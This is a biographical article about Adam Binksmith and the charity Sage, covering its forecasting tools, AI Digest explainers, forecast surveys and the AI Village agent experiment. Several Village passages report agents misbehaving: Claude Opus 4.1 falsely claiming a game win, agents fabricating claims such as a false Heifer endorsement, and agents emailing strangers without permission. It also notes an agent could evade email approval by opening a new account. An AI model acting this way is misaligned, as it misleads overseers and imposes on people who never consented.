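# Adam Binksmith: his career at Sage, from forecasting tools to AI Digest and the AI Village

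## Before Sage, and how he came to lead it

Adam Binksmith directs Sage, a small US charity that builds software for forecasting and for understanding artificial intelligence. Sage, legally named Sage Future, Inc, is unrelated to the accounting software company. It makes Fatebook, a tool for recording predictions with probabilities and scoring them later, and Quantified Intuitions, a website of exercises for estimating quantities and judging one's own confidence. Since October 2023 it has also run AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers and demos about what AI systems can do. In April 2025 it launched the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents (AI models set up to take actions over many steps) pursue open-ended goals together. Sage describes its mission on AI Digest's "About" page as building "tools to make sense of the future".

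Binksmith worked under the name Adam Binks until about 2024, so that is the name to search for to find his earlier work. But Sage still listed him as Adam Binks in June 2025, and his 2022 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum now appear under Binksmith.

### Forecasting with probabilities

Much of Sage's work relies on stating beliefs about the future as numbers and later checking what happened. A colleague can score the forecast "70% that we finish by March", but not "we'll likely finish by March", because one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. In *Quantified Intuitions*, its 2022 announcement of the website of that name, Sage made this complaint about people who felt uneasy putting numbers on their hunches and kept to words such as "plausible".

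It is hard to judge a forecaster by a single forecast, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches the results over many forecasts. If someone gave 70% to a hundred events, they were well calibrated at that level if about seventy happened, overconfident if only fifty did, and underconfident if ninety did. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and answers "30%" every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

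In forum comments from 2023, Binks described how the habit of forecasting might fit into an ordinary job. A team could forecast at the start of each project how long it will take. In a weekly review with a manager, an employee could estimate the chance of meeting each goal, and the two could discuss how to raise it. Colleagues who disagree about priorities could turn the disagreement into a question with a checkable answer and ask the whole team for probabilities. The examples were hypothetical, and he was asking for people who wanted to try something similar.

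### Research at St Andrews

Before Sage, Binksmith was a doctoral student in human-computer interaction at the University of St Andrews, where he researched mapping tools for forecasting and thinking. He left the PhD to work on Sage. According to his guest biography on the podcast platform Podbean, his background is in computer science, philosophy and rationality research.

His 2022 journal article, *Representational transformations* (Binks, Toniolo and Nacenta), examines how writers use diagrams as they work towards a finished text. Alice Toniolo was a colleague at St Andrews, and Miguel Nacenta worked at the University of Victoria in Canada. Earlier research had found that students who learned to draw argument maps (diagrams with claims in boxes and arrows for support and opposition) improved their essays more than students taught by traditional methods. Most of those studies were based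 on grades for the finished essays. Binks and his co-authors wanted to observe the writing process, so they built a program to do it.

The program, Write Reason, puts a text editor and a blank canvas side by side. On the canvas the writer makes boxes and joins them with arrows that mean "supports", "opposes", "expands" or anything else the writer chooses. Dragging a box into the essay turns it into a highlighted section, and dragging a phrase out of the essay makes a box. Boxes linked to text in the essay are red and the rest are blue, so the writer can see which ideas are not yet in the essay. Write Reason also kept a log of every action, which let the researchers replay how each essay was written.

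In the first test, twenty-four students tried Write Reason in a laboratory. Each wrote two short essays, one on shared spaces in urban planning and one on the regulation of genetic biohacking, using Write Reason for one and a plain text editor for the other. They had five minutes to read a fact sheet and fifteen to write. Three philosophy PhD students then marked the essays out of ten on five criteria, without knowing which tool the writer had used.

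The new tool did not help. Essays written in the plain editor averaged higher on all five criteria, though only the gap in persuasiveness (5.31 against 4.40) was statistically significant, and one significant result in five comparisons is weak evidence. Essays written in Write Reason were also shorter, averaging 222 words against 275. Some students complained that the map had taken up time they needed for writing. Binks and colleagues decided that fifteen minutes was too short to learn much about academic writing, and gave the next group far longer.

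In the main study, 20 other St Andrews students each wrote about 700 words. They worked remotely, with a target of 100 minutes spread over up to a week, kept diaries, and were interviewed for half an hour. This time everyone used Write Reason, because the aim was to describe what writers do with maps, not to test whether maps help.

The researchers designed the program assuming that a writer would make one map and one essay, with the same ideas in both. Only nine students made exactly one of each. Nine others made more, such as a second map or a text outline, and two skipped the map. None of the 18 who drew maps simply wrote the map out as prose. On average, 86% of a student's boxes appeared in the essay in some form, but about a quarter of the essay's words had no counterpart on the map. Students also didn't follow their maps in an orderly way. A rule that follows each branch to its end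 predicted the next idea in the essay about 55% of the time, and a rule that crosses the map level by level was right 39% of the time.

This led to the paper's central idea, the "representational transformation", which is the step from one form to another, such as from fact sheet to map or from map to essay. Binks and colleagues argue that much of the important thinking happens during that step, as writers drop some ideas, expand others and add new ones. Seventeen students at some point finished one form before starting the next, and five worked back and forth between two. In *Congratulations to Adam Binks, Alice Toniolo and Miguel Nacenta* (2022), the St Andrews HCI Research Group gives the lesson for toolmakers: plenty of software helps people make a map or a text, but very little helps them get from one to the other.

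The study did not establish whether any of this produces better essays. Essays tended to score higher when a single box grew into several sentences, and lower on structure when each box became just one sentence. But none of the 165 correlations the team calculated stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. The description of how students worked is more reliable because it comes from logs of what they did, though it covers only 20 students at one university, all working from a supplied fact sheet.

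### Clearer Thinking and the student groups

Binksmith also worked as a researcher at Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes short online tools about rationality and psychology for the general public. In June 2022 he posted the announcement of its new grant programme, which is the part of the programme that carries his name. Clearer Thinking planned to support around 20 projects aimed at improving the future, with at least $10,000 each and possibly up to $500,000. It had shortened the first application form so that applicants could finish it in 20 minutes, and it went on to evaluate more than 630 proposals.

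At St Andrews he set up a chapter of One for the World, a charity that asks students and professionals to pledge a share of their income to effective charities. He also helped run EA St Andrews, the university's effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Sage's first users came largely from this movement, and the 2022 announcement of Quantified Intuitions addressed its members directly.

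### The founding of Sage

Three other people founded Sage while Binksmith was still a doctoral student. In *Quantified Intuitions*, Sage listed them as Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin, with Yagudin as a part-time adviser. Lifland, who had worked on the AI research assistant Elicit, began working full-time on Sage in mid-January 2022 and was its director when it was formally established that April. Ho was the founding engineer. Lifland and Yagudin also run Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who do paid work.

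Their first plan was a pilot forecasting platform where a paid team would make predictions on questions that mattered to research. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for it. Sage built a test version of the platform, but the research pilot went badly. Sage said this was because good forecasters had little time to spare, and because it was hard to write questions that touched the main disagreements in AI governance and could also "resolve", meaning that someone could later establish the answer. For example, "will regulation slow dangerous AI research?" is an important question, but there is no obvious date on which anyone could settle it.

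Meanwhile, Lifland was coming to think that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, was extremely important, and that pooling many people's forecasts was not a promising way to work on it. In July 2022 he stopped working full-time at Sage but stayed on as an adviser. Sage turned from the platform to training exercises, and Ho wrote most of the software. In one exercise, Pastcasting, users forecast questions that are already settled but whose answers they don't know, so they learn immediately how they did instead of waiting months. In October 2022 Ho also became an adviser and took a job at ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR.

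### From work trial to director

Binksmith started a work trial at Sage in November 2022. By then none of the three founders worked there full-time. Sage had just lost its engineer, and it lost its first funder that month when FTX collapsed and the staff of the Future Fund resigned. Earlier that year Sage had written that it had no concrete plans to hire but might one day want a software engineer, a product manager or a generalist, and Binksmith's job eventually included parts of all three roles.

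Binksmith worked part-time until February 2023 and then full-time. His posts on the Effective Altruism Forum fit those dates. His 2022 posts are the Clearer Thinking announcement and a short piece on prestige and impact. The earliest Sage item is a monthly estimation game, posted from Sage's own account on February 20, 2023. He began posting about Fatebook under his own name that May.

In mid-2024 Binksmith's title was acting director. He designed and built the products, ran operations, managed contractors, handled outreach and communications, and helped the board set strategy. The founders, Lifland, Yagudin and Ho, made up the board and advised the charity. They were in touch with him daily on Slack and held a call every three weeks. In an ordinary week each gave Sage a few hours at most, and Yagudin saved much of his time for about one intensive week a quarter. Lifland also kept the title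 of president. Sage had two other employees who had started or were about to, the first of whom joined in July 2024. Binksmith took over from Lifland as head of Sage sometime between November 2022 and the summer of 2024.

By June 2025, Binksmith was director of Sage, no longer acting director. On AI Digest's fundraising page on the grant platform Manifund, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, Sage listed him as in charge of strategy, hiring, product direction, fundraising and managing the team. He had also led Sage's forecasting and reasoning projects until about January 2025, and he was still building explainers himself.

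### Whether he is a founder

Writers who name Binksmith's post at Sage call him its director, as in Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. Other descriptions from outside Sage could make him sound like its founder. Cognitive Revolution's producers introduced him as "founder of AI Digest" in *The AI Village*, a podcast episode from July 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called him "AI Village co-creator" in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. These descriptions refer to projects that began after he joined the charity. They are fair enough, although Yagudin developed the initial concept for AI Digest.

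Sage was already publishing under its own name in 2022, so it cannot have been founded in 2024, the year of establishment given in GoFundMe's charity listing *Sage Future, Inc*. A 2024 founding would also put Binksmith at Sage before it existed.

Accounts of Sage's founding differ slightly in how many founders they name. Sage named three in 2022. On the 2025 fundraising page, AI Digest listed all three men as founding advisors, but described only Lifland as having "previously founded Sage" and called Ho its founding engineer. In a comment there, Joel Becker, a donor who disclosed that he was friends with Lifland and Yagudin, called them "two of the founders". MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in Lifland's biography that "he cofounded" Sage. These accounts are compatible, and none of them names Binksmith as a founder.

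Sage did not call Binksmith a founder or co-founder of the charity in the 2022 announcement or the 2025 fundraising page, and he does not call himself one in his forum profiles under either surname. He writes there only that he is building tools at Sage, and that he was previously doing a PhD and worked at Clearer Thinking.

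## From forecasting tools to AI Digest

When Binksmith arrived, Sage had two finished tools, Pastcasting and a calibration game, both mostly written by Aaron Ho and available on the Quantified Intuitions website. Under Binksmith, Sage added a monthly estimation game and Fatebook. In October 2023, it began explaining AI to the public.

### The exercises on Quantified Intuitions

In the calibration game, players answer trivia questions by giving a range of numbers and saying how sure they are that the range contains the answer. Many of the questions came from a set of flashcards on numbers useful to effective altruists. Sage conceded in *Quantified Intuitions* that its questions were less varied than those in a similar app from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but thought its game was nicer to use in some ways.

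Pastcasting trains more forecasting skills than a calibration game does. Sage explained in *Introducing Pastcasting* that a calibration game only exercises the skill of putting a number on a hunch, while forecasters also have to find comparable past cases, extend trends and decide which news to trust. In Pastcasting, players forecast settled questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as of a date before the answer came out. They can search the web, but only for pages from before that date. They can also choose archived copies, since a live page may have changed and give the answer away.

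The score compares the player's forecast with the crowd's forecast at the time. It is the logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of the crowd's. If the crowd said 60% and the player says 80%, then with natural logarithms the player gains about 0.29 if the event happened and loses about 0.69 if it didn't. A player who copies the crowd scores zero. Exaggerating lowers a player's expected score. In this example, a player who believes the probability is 80% can expect to gain about 0.09 by saying so, but to lose about 0.05 by saying 95%.

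One later reviewer, who had used Pastcasting a little, found it hard to use. He also ran into a problem with the method itself. He sometimes remembered that an event had happened, but it had happened after the question's deadline. Sage provided a button for skipping questions whose answers the player knows, but that doesn't help much when the player remembers an event but not its date.

Sage launched the Estimation Game in February 2023. Each month it set ten Fermi questions, which ask for a rough figure that few people know but many could work out. *The Estimation Game* uses the example of the number of piano tuners in New York. A player might guess that the city has eight million people and one piano for every 50 people, or 160,000 pianos. If each piano needs tuning once a year and a tuner can do 800 a year, the city needs about 200 tuners. Any of those guesses could be badly wrong, but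 the player can see which one matters most and discuss it.

Teams or single players played for 10 to 40 minutes, then compared scores on a worldwide leaderboard. In *The Estimation Game*, Sage credited the idea to Chana Messinger of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sage designed the game so local groups could run it as a ready-made event. Hanna Pálya, a contractor whom Binksmith managed, researched and wrote most of the questions in about four and a half hours a month.

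### Fatebook

Misha Yagudin developed the initial concept for Fatebook. Binksmith designed and built it with help from contractors, and first released it in May 2023 as a tool for Slack, the workplace chat program. Francis Priestland helped build that version. Binksmith explained in *Fatebook for Slack* that someone asks a question in a channel, everyone there can give a probability, and the asker later records what happened. On Fatebook's page for Slack users, Daniel Reeves, a co-founder of the goal-tracking company Beeminder, wrote that his team had asked whether a trial feature would eventually go to all users, and that the answer helped them decide whether it was worth the work. Sage's staff also used the tool, and one of Fatebook's developers wrote in *Concrete benefits of making predictions* that sharing forecasts had made it easier to talk with the team about project timelines, hiring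 and strategy.

The website followed in July 2023, with support from the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. Binksmith emphasised speed most in the announcement, *Fatebook*. The user types a question, such as "Will I finish the report by Friday?", and gives a probability. If the question contains a date, Fatebook fills in the deadline. At the deadline, Fatebook emails the user, who marks the question yes, no or ambiguous. Over time, the site builds a calibration chart and a Brier score for each user.

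The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, those forecasts average 0.21. An overconfident forecaster who says 90% about the same events averages 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything.

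The score also depends on which questions a person asks. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by forecasting only near-certainties, so two people's scores are hard to compare unless they answered the same questions. In the comments on *Introducing Fatebook*, the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one user said he would forecast with high confidence that he'd finish a task by the end of the day, then usually finish it to protect his score. This may help him get work done, but it makes the score a poor measure of his foresight.

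Fatebook keeps predictions private unless the user shares them, which suits questions about jobs or personal plans. When a user asked about privacy, Binksmith replied that he and two other developers could technically open the database, but had committed not to read anyone's questions without permission. He called Fatebook in many ways a successor to PredictionBook, a site then more than 11 years old, and let PredictionBook users import their old forecasts.

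Jarred Filmer, another contractor, led the work on a version of Fatebook for the Chrome browser, which Binksmith announced in February 2024. It lets people put a forecast inside a Google document, where readers can add their own probabilities beside the author's. The example in *Fatebook for Chrome* is a report on AI progress that gives an 80% chance that OpenAI will make the most capable language model in 2026. One LessWrong user called Fatebook a "game changer" for his decisions, singled out the Chrome version as crucial, and gave Sage $1,000. But few people used the Chrome version, whose store listing showed 263 users in early 2025.

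### The turn to AI Digest

Yagudin also came up with the initial idea for AI Digest, and Binksmith again led the work. Sage argued that policymakers and the public need to understand AI but can't keep up with it, and that reading reports is no substitute for seeing what the models do. It sums up AI Digest's style as "Show, rather than tell". The work still starts with forecasting. The team predicts which AI abilities will matter most in the coming months and years, studies them with outside experts and through its own experiments, and then builds something the reader can try.

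*How fast is AI improving?* (2023), which Sage has called AI Digest's most popular explainer, opens with four OpenAI models answering the same prompt. GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-3.5 (2022) get it wrong, and GPT-4 (2023) gets it right. Readers can then choose other kinds of question to test the models on before reading about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to measure progress.

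The explainer gives rough training costs for three of the models: $4,600 for GPT-2, $690,000 for GPT-3 and $50 million for GPT-4. It uses them to illustrate that performance usually improves as companies spend more on training. It also says that, as a general trend, spending on the most capable systems has tripled each year since 2009. At that rate, spending would have risen 81-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it rose nearly 11,000-fold. The opening comparison is vivid partly because spending on these models grew so much faster than the trend.

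In 2021, entrants in a forecasting tournament expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to reach 13% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The real scores were about 50% and 70%. From this, AI Digest concludes that people can expect future models to be better without knowing how much better they will be at a particular task.

Then the reader watches GPT-4 work as an AI agent. AI Digest's team let it run commands on a computer and gave it an exercise from a hacking competition. GPT-4 downloaded the code of a rock-paper-scissors game, found a weakness and used it to win every round. The team says on the page that it chose a successful example and that such agents were unreliable at the time. The warning is important because a demonstration like this shows that a model can do something, but not how often it will.

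AI Digest says it wants readers to draw their own conclusions, but this explainer draws some for them. Its later parts cover possible misuse and the weakness of developers' safeguards, and it ends with proposals for regulation and more safety research. It goes out of date quickly, since the newest model it covers is GPT-4. In June 2025 Sage was planning to overhaul it so that it would stay up to date.

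### Two teams

Until mid-2024 Binksmith ran both the forecasting tools and AI Digest with the help of contractors and the founders. Sage then hired separately for each. Zak Miller joined the AI Digest team in July 2024. He had taught philosophy at the University of Oklahoma and worked as a software engineer at Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. Jonny Spicer, a former software engineer at Amazon and the property website Zoopla, was due to start on the forecasting tools that September. The forecasting tools and AI Digest had separate funding in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting* describes the grant for developing and maintaining Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions.

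Sage wanted one more engineer for each team, but later said hiring had been difficult in 2024. By June 2025 three people worked on AI Digest: Binksmith, Miller and Shoshannah Tekofsky, a data scientist who wrote explainers and led outreach. Binksmith no longer led the forecasting side but still helped maintain its tools. The forecasting staff were looking into new products that would use AI to help people reason.

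The two older tools remain part of Sage, but it's unclear how much maintenance they get in late 2026. Metacast's *Adam Binksmith from Sage* (2025), a podcast listing from October 2025, included both in his work, and Sage's donation page, *Sage Future*, still listed them in June 2026. One of Fatebook's developers had earlier told a LessWrong user that other projects left little time for it. Fatebook's code is open source, so people outside Sage can contribute to it. AI Digest is clearly active. In November 2026 its home page, *Interactive AI explainers*, had plenty of recent posts, nearly all of them about the AI Village.

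### Who AI Digest reaches

In June 2025 Sage reported that AI Digest had published 10 explainers and demos and had about 15,000 mailing list subscribers. The UK civil service was using the explainer "How fast is AI improving?" and a demo of AI agents in its training on advanced AI. Several courses on AI safety and policy also used the site's material, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had included a screenshot from the explainer in a conference talk.

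The civil service training is the best sign that AI Digest reaches people in government, though Sage had not designed the material especially for policymakers. But these are Sage's own figures from a fundraising page, and they don't show how many officials took the training or what they did differently afterwards. Sage acknowledged that, because it gives everything away online, it can't easily measure its reach among policy staff or its effect on them, and it expected to miss the uses that mattered most. It gave the hypothetical example of a White House aide changing a senior official's mind by mentioning one of the site's charts in conversation. Sage therefore planned to collect reports of important uses rather than try to increase page views.

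Press attention was limited before the AI Village. Sage approached journalists from WIRED and The Deep View, who interviewed Binksmith about an elections demo, but neither outlet published an article on it.

### The forecasting surveys

At the end of 2024, when people were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall, Sage combined its work on forecasting and AI in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which asked people to write down what they expected from the coming year. Lifland, by then a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the future of AI, led the surveys, chose the scoring method and decided how each question had turned out. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gave a progress report in May 2025, based on 421 respondents.

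*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* has the final results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote it with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
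| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but 275 of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The organisers put o3's score at about 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

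Some of the misses came partly from the survey itself. It gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, because Binksmith and colleagues didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Even if revenue had tripled from there, it would only have reached $19.2 billion, so most of that miss came from underestimating how fast the companies would grow.

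The respondents were also not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Sage found most of them through AI Digest's newsletter and X account. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity.

Writing questions that could later be resolved was a problem for the survey, as it had been for Sage's first forecasting platform. Four questions depended on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, and OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave two of the four unresolved, one on persuasion and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons question eventually resolved as yes, leaving only the persuasion question unresolved.

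The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* again covered benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion.

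## The AI Village and his present role

The AI Village is AI Digest's biggest project. Each agent has its own computer and shares a group chat with the others, and the public can watch online. The agents started on April 1 or 2, 2025 (Sage's pages differ by a day). About a week later, Binksmith announced the project in *Introducing the AI Village*. He described the goal as raising as much money for charity as possible. By then, the first four agents had picked Helen Keller International, set up a JustGiving fundraising page and collected $300. He called them "often highly incompetent". GPT-4o, the weakest, kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, and the team didn't know why.

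In *Season 1 Recap*, Shoshannah Tekofsky credited the idea for the Village to Daniel Kokotajlo, who formerly worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*. Binksmith hadn't said in the launch post whose idea it was. Kokotajlo had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goals, and streaming it all. Sage tried the format with four agents and one shared goal. By June 2025 Kokotajlo was also advising Sage on the Village.

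### How the agents work

The agents run on the same models that people use in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Binksmith explained how the agents act in *How the AI Village works*, a June 2026 Q&A. The Village's server sends the model a description of its situation, its saved notes and the latest events. The model replies with one action, such as clicking a point on the screen or posting in the group chat. The server carries out the action and sends back a screenshot, and the model then picks its next action.

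A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so each agent keeps notes. In the 2026 version, the software prompts the agent after every 40 actions to write down what to remember, then starts a new session with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. This lets agents keep going for months, but they lose some information along the way. Binksmith gave the example of an agent that drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again.

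In his July 2025 interview on Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith gave his colleague Zak Miller all the credit for building the first version of this software, which they adapted from an Anthropic demo. The team tried to add as little structure as possible, because an aid designed around GPT-4o's weaknesses might hinder a better model later.

Poor results could still come from the software rather than the model, so Sage ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in the Village on software based on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Over four months the team noticed no major difference between the two copies. They didn't measure this, but they would probably have noticed if the Village's usual software were a large handicap.

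### The first two goals

The agents worked on the charity goal for 30 days, about two hours a day. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most, creating the first fundraising page, running a Twitter account and sending out a press release. Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot. The agents also spent a lot of time writing documents and progress trackers until the team urged them to do something else.

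For their second goal, the agents decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story easily but spent about 14 days looking for a venue with an imaginary budget of $2,000. Eventually Binksmith suggested a park. The agents chose one in San Francisco and found a volunteer host through Twitter and email, and 23 people came to hear the story. Binksmith said on the podcast that the guests mostly saw the parts that had worked.

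People helped the agents achieve both results. Until August 2025, anyone watching could write in the group chat, and viewers often got the agents unstuck or sent them on errands. Sage then closed the chat to see what the agents would do by themselves. In 2026 a more capable group of agents tried fundraising again and raised only $510. Tekofsky's main explanation in *More capable AI, less money raised* was that fewer people were excited to follow along, and viewers had been the main donors the first time.

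In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, gives another reason fundraising was hard. During a campaign for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more work into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. By then they also had rules against contacting strangers.

### Who does what

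In June 2025, Sage wrote on AI Digest's fundraising page that Miller led the Village and was expected to spend most of the next few months on it. Tekofsky handled outreach, and Binksmith managed the team.

He also sent the agents goals and sometimes corrected them in the chat. Once he pointed out that they were wasting time sharing Google Docs when they could post in the chat. The agents then banned Google Docs and began writing documents on their own computers, where the other agents couldn't open them.

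Tekofsky wrote eight of the 12 posts on AI Digest's *Village blog* up to March 2026, and Binksmith wrote two. Outside observers wrote one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the agents, wrote another about its attempt to sell T-shirts.

Binksmith's two posts are the launch post and *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, which covers a week in August 2025 when seven agents tried to finish as many computer games as they could. They played for three hours a day over five days and won none. GPT-5 spent most of the week on Minesweeper, making moves that Binksmith thought were about as good as random. OpenAI's o3 spent almost the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. Its notes still contained old tasks about the spreadsheet, and it kept treating them as current. Claude Opus 4 probably had the best result, solving one of six word puzzles in a daily game.

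Claude Opus 4.1 reported winning a game of Mahjong Solitaire, but Binksmith checked and found that it hadn't matched any tiles. The AI-written summary of that week on AI Digest's public timeline of the Village still describes Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for finishing that game. Because of errors like this, the signed posts are better evidence than the summaries, which AI Digest labels as possibly inaccurate.

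Binksmith attributed much of the failure to weak vision and spatial reasoning. He noted that similar models had finished Pokémon Red with software built for that game, so the week didn't show the best they could do. He was testing how well they did with only general tools. The Village returned to playing games in June 2026, and the summary in AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with beating twelve games.

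### Interviews about the Village

The Village brought Sage press attention. TechCrunch approached Sage and interviewed Binksmith for an article in spring 2025. His Cognitive Revolution episode followed on July 2.

On the podcast he said that if he were building a team of agents to get things done, he would probably use four copies of Claude Opus 4. He found o3 much more likely to make things up, which was worse in a group because the other agents could copy its false claims into their notes and keep relying on them. He was also surprised by how little the agents learned about their own weaknesses. Unlike a person, they seldom looked for a way to avoid a computer task they kept failing at.

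### The emails of December 2025

On December 22, 2025, Binksmith gave the Village's ten agents a holiday goal, to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. His message is in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). He told them an act would count only if they got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. They checked carefully that each email had gone out, but very few people wrote back.

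On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. It had found his address in the public record of a code change. Pike responded on Bluesky, attacking the money and equipment that go into AI and AI's effects on society. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, also received an email and replied "Stop." Another developer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people wasn't kindness.

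Willison traced Pike's email through the Village's records. He thought the experiment was interesting and expected agents to make mistakes, but he objected to Sage letting them email strangers without a human checking the messages first. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no role in running the Village.

Binksmith responded on Twitter that Sage had given the agents email accounts to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He said the team had now told them to stop sending unsolicited emails. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner". In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, a report for the technology site Gizmodo, Tom Hawking called the response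 "breezy" and mocked Binksmith's description of Pike's "strong negative experience".

Binksmith also said that the agents hadn't emailed many people "until recently", but Sage had known about the problem for at least a month. In November it had reported that four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, though the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Some were part of an October goal to reduce global poverty. According to Kozobarich, the agents turned a polite, probably automatic, rejection from the charity Heifer International into an endorsement of their benefits checker, and eventually told other people that Heifer was using it and had cut its screening time by 90%.

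On December 26 Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Later that day he extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub, where programmers share code. By June 2026 Sage required agents to get approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people. An agent has to send Sage the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if they think it will substantially benefit the recipient. Agents can still reply to people who write to them, and they can contact other AI agents freely.

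That gives Willison the human review he asked for, but it depends on the agents following instructions. Willison noted that an agent with a whole computer and a web browser could always open a new email account.

### The Village and Sage in 2026

The Village has grown since its first season. Sage raised its running time from two hours each weekday to three in July 2025 and four that October. In June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents. Sage usually divided them between two chat rooms to compare them, one for the best model from each leading developer and one for the rest. The running time is now eight hours, according to the AI Village newsletter, and Kozobarich counted 27 agents.

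Most weeks the agents get a new goal on Monday and one to four further messages from staff. They produce far more than Sage's small team can read. In June 2026 Binksmith announced that researchers could have the full transcripts, which then covered more than a year. On the download page, AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset*, Sage advises researchers to treat an agent's account of events as a claim to check against the screenshots. AI Digest has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the data and writing up the findings. It has also announced the winners of a "Swarmchasing Hackathon" and published highlights for July 2026.

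On his website, Eli Lifland describes Sage, the charity Binksmith directs, as now primarily focused on the Village, which Binksmith introduced in 2025. Hawking gave Binksmith's title as Sage director in December 2025. In the June 2026 questions and answers, Binksmith wrote for the team about its plans to expand the Village and invited people to apply for jobs on it.

Tekofsky still writes most of the posts. On the AI Village newsletter, she is credited with the reports from March, May and July 2026, and Binksmith with the June Q&A. Tekofsky also set the agents' goal for the games week that June. Sage described Miller as the Village's lead in June 2025, so the division of work among the three may have changed since.

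## Who has paid for the work

Sage gives its tools away, so it depends on grants and donations. Its largest disclosed funder is Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants of $550,000 in 2024. The Village has also brought in money from individuals, some of whom know the people behind Sage well.

### The first two years

The FTX Future Fund paid for Sage's forecasting pilot. In a June 2022 update, it named Sage among the applicants that had sent it new, interesting and large proposals. The fund had received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. It didn't say how much it gave Sage, but the amount can't have been more than about $721,600 in 2022, which was Sage's total revenue that year according to tax figures on Siviq, a website that summarises charities' filings.

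Sage then had almost no income until 2024. Its revenue for 2023 was $3,975, so the Atlas Fellowship, which supported the Fatebook website that July, may have helped in some way other than a cash grant to Sage. When FTX collapsed, Sage still had enough savings to build Fatebook and start AI Digest. It had spent about $228,000 in 2022 and ended that year with about $494,000, enough for roughly two more years at the same rate.

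### Open Philanthropy's grants

One of the two 2024 grants, made under Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, was for Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions. The other was for AI Digest's explainers and demos, which Open Philanthropy counted as work on the risks of advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Sage — AI Explainers* (2024) dates that grant to May 2024. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money.

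Open Philanthropy also paid Sage $7,275 to write forecasting questions about AI in 2025. According to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*, this was a contract, and Open Philanthropy doesn't usually publish pages for those. Sage may therefore have had other small contracts that aren't public.

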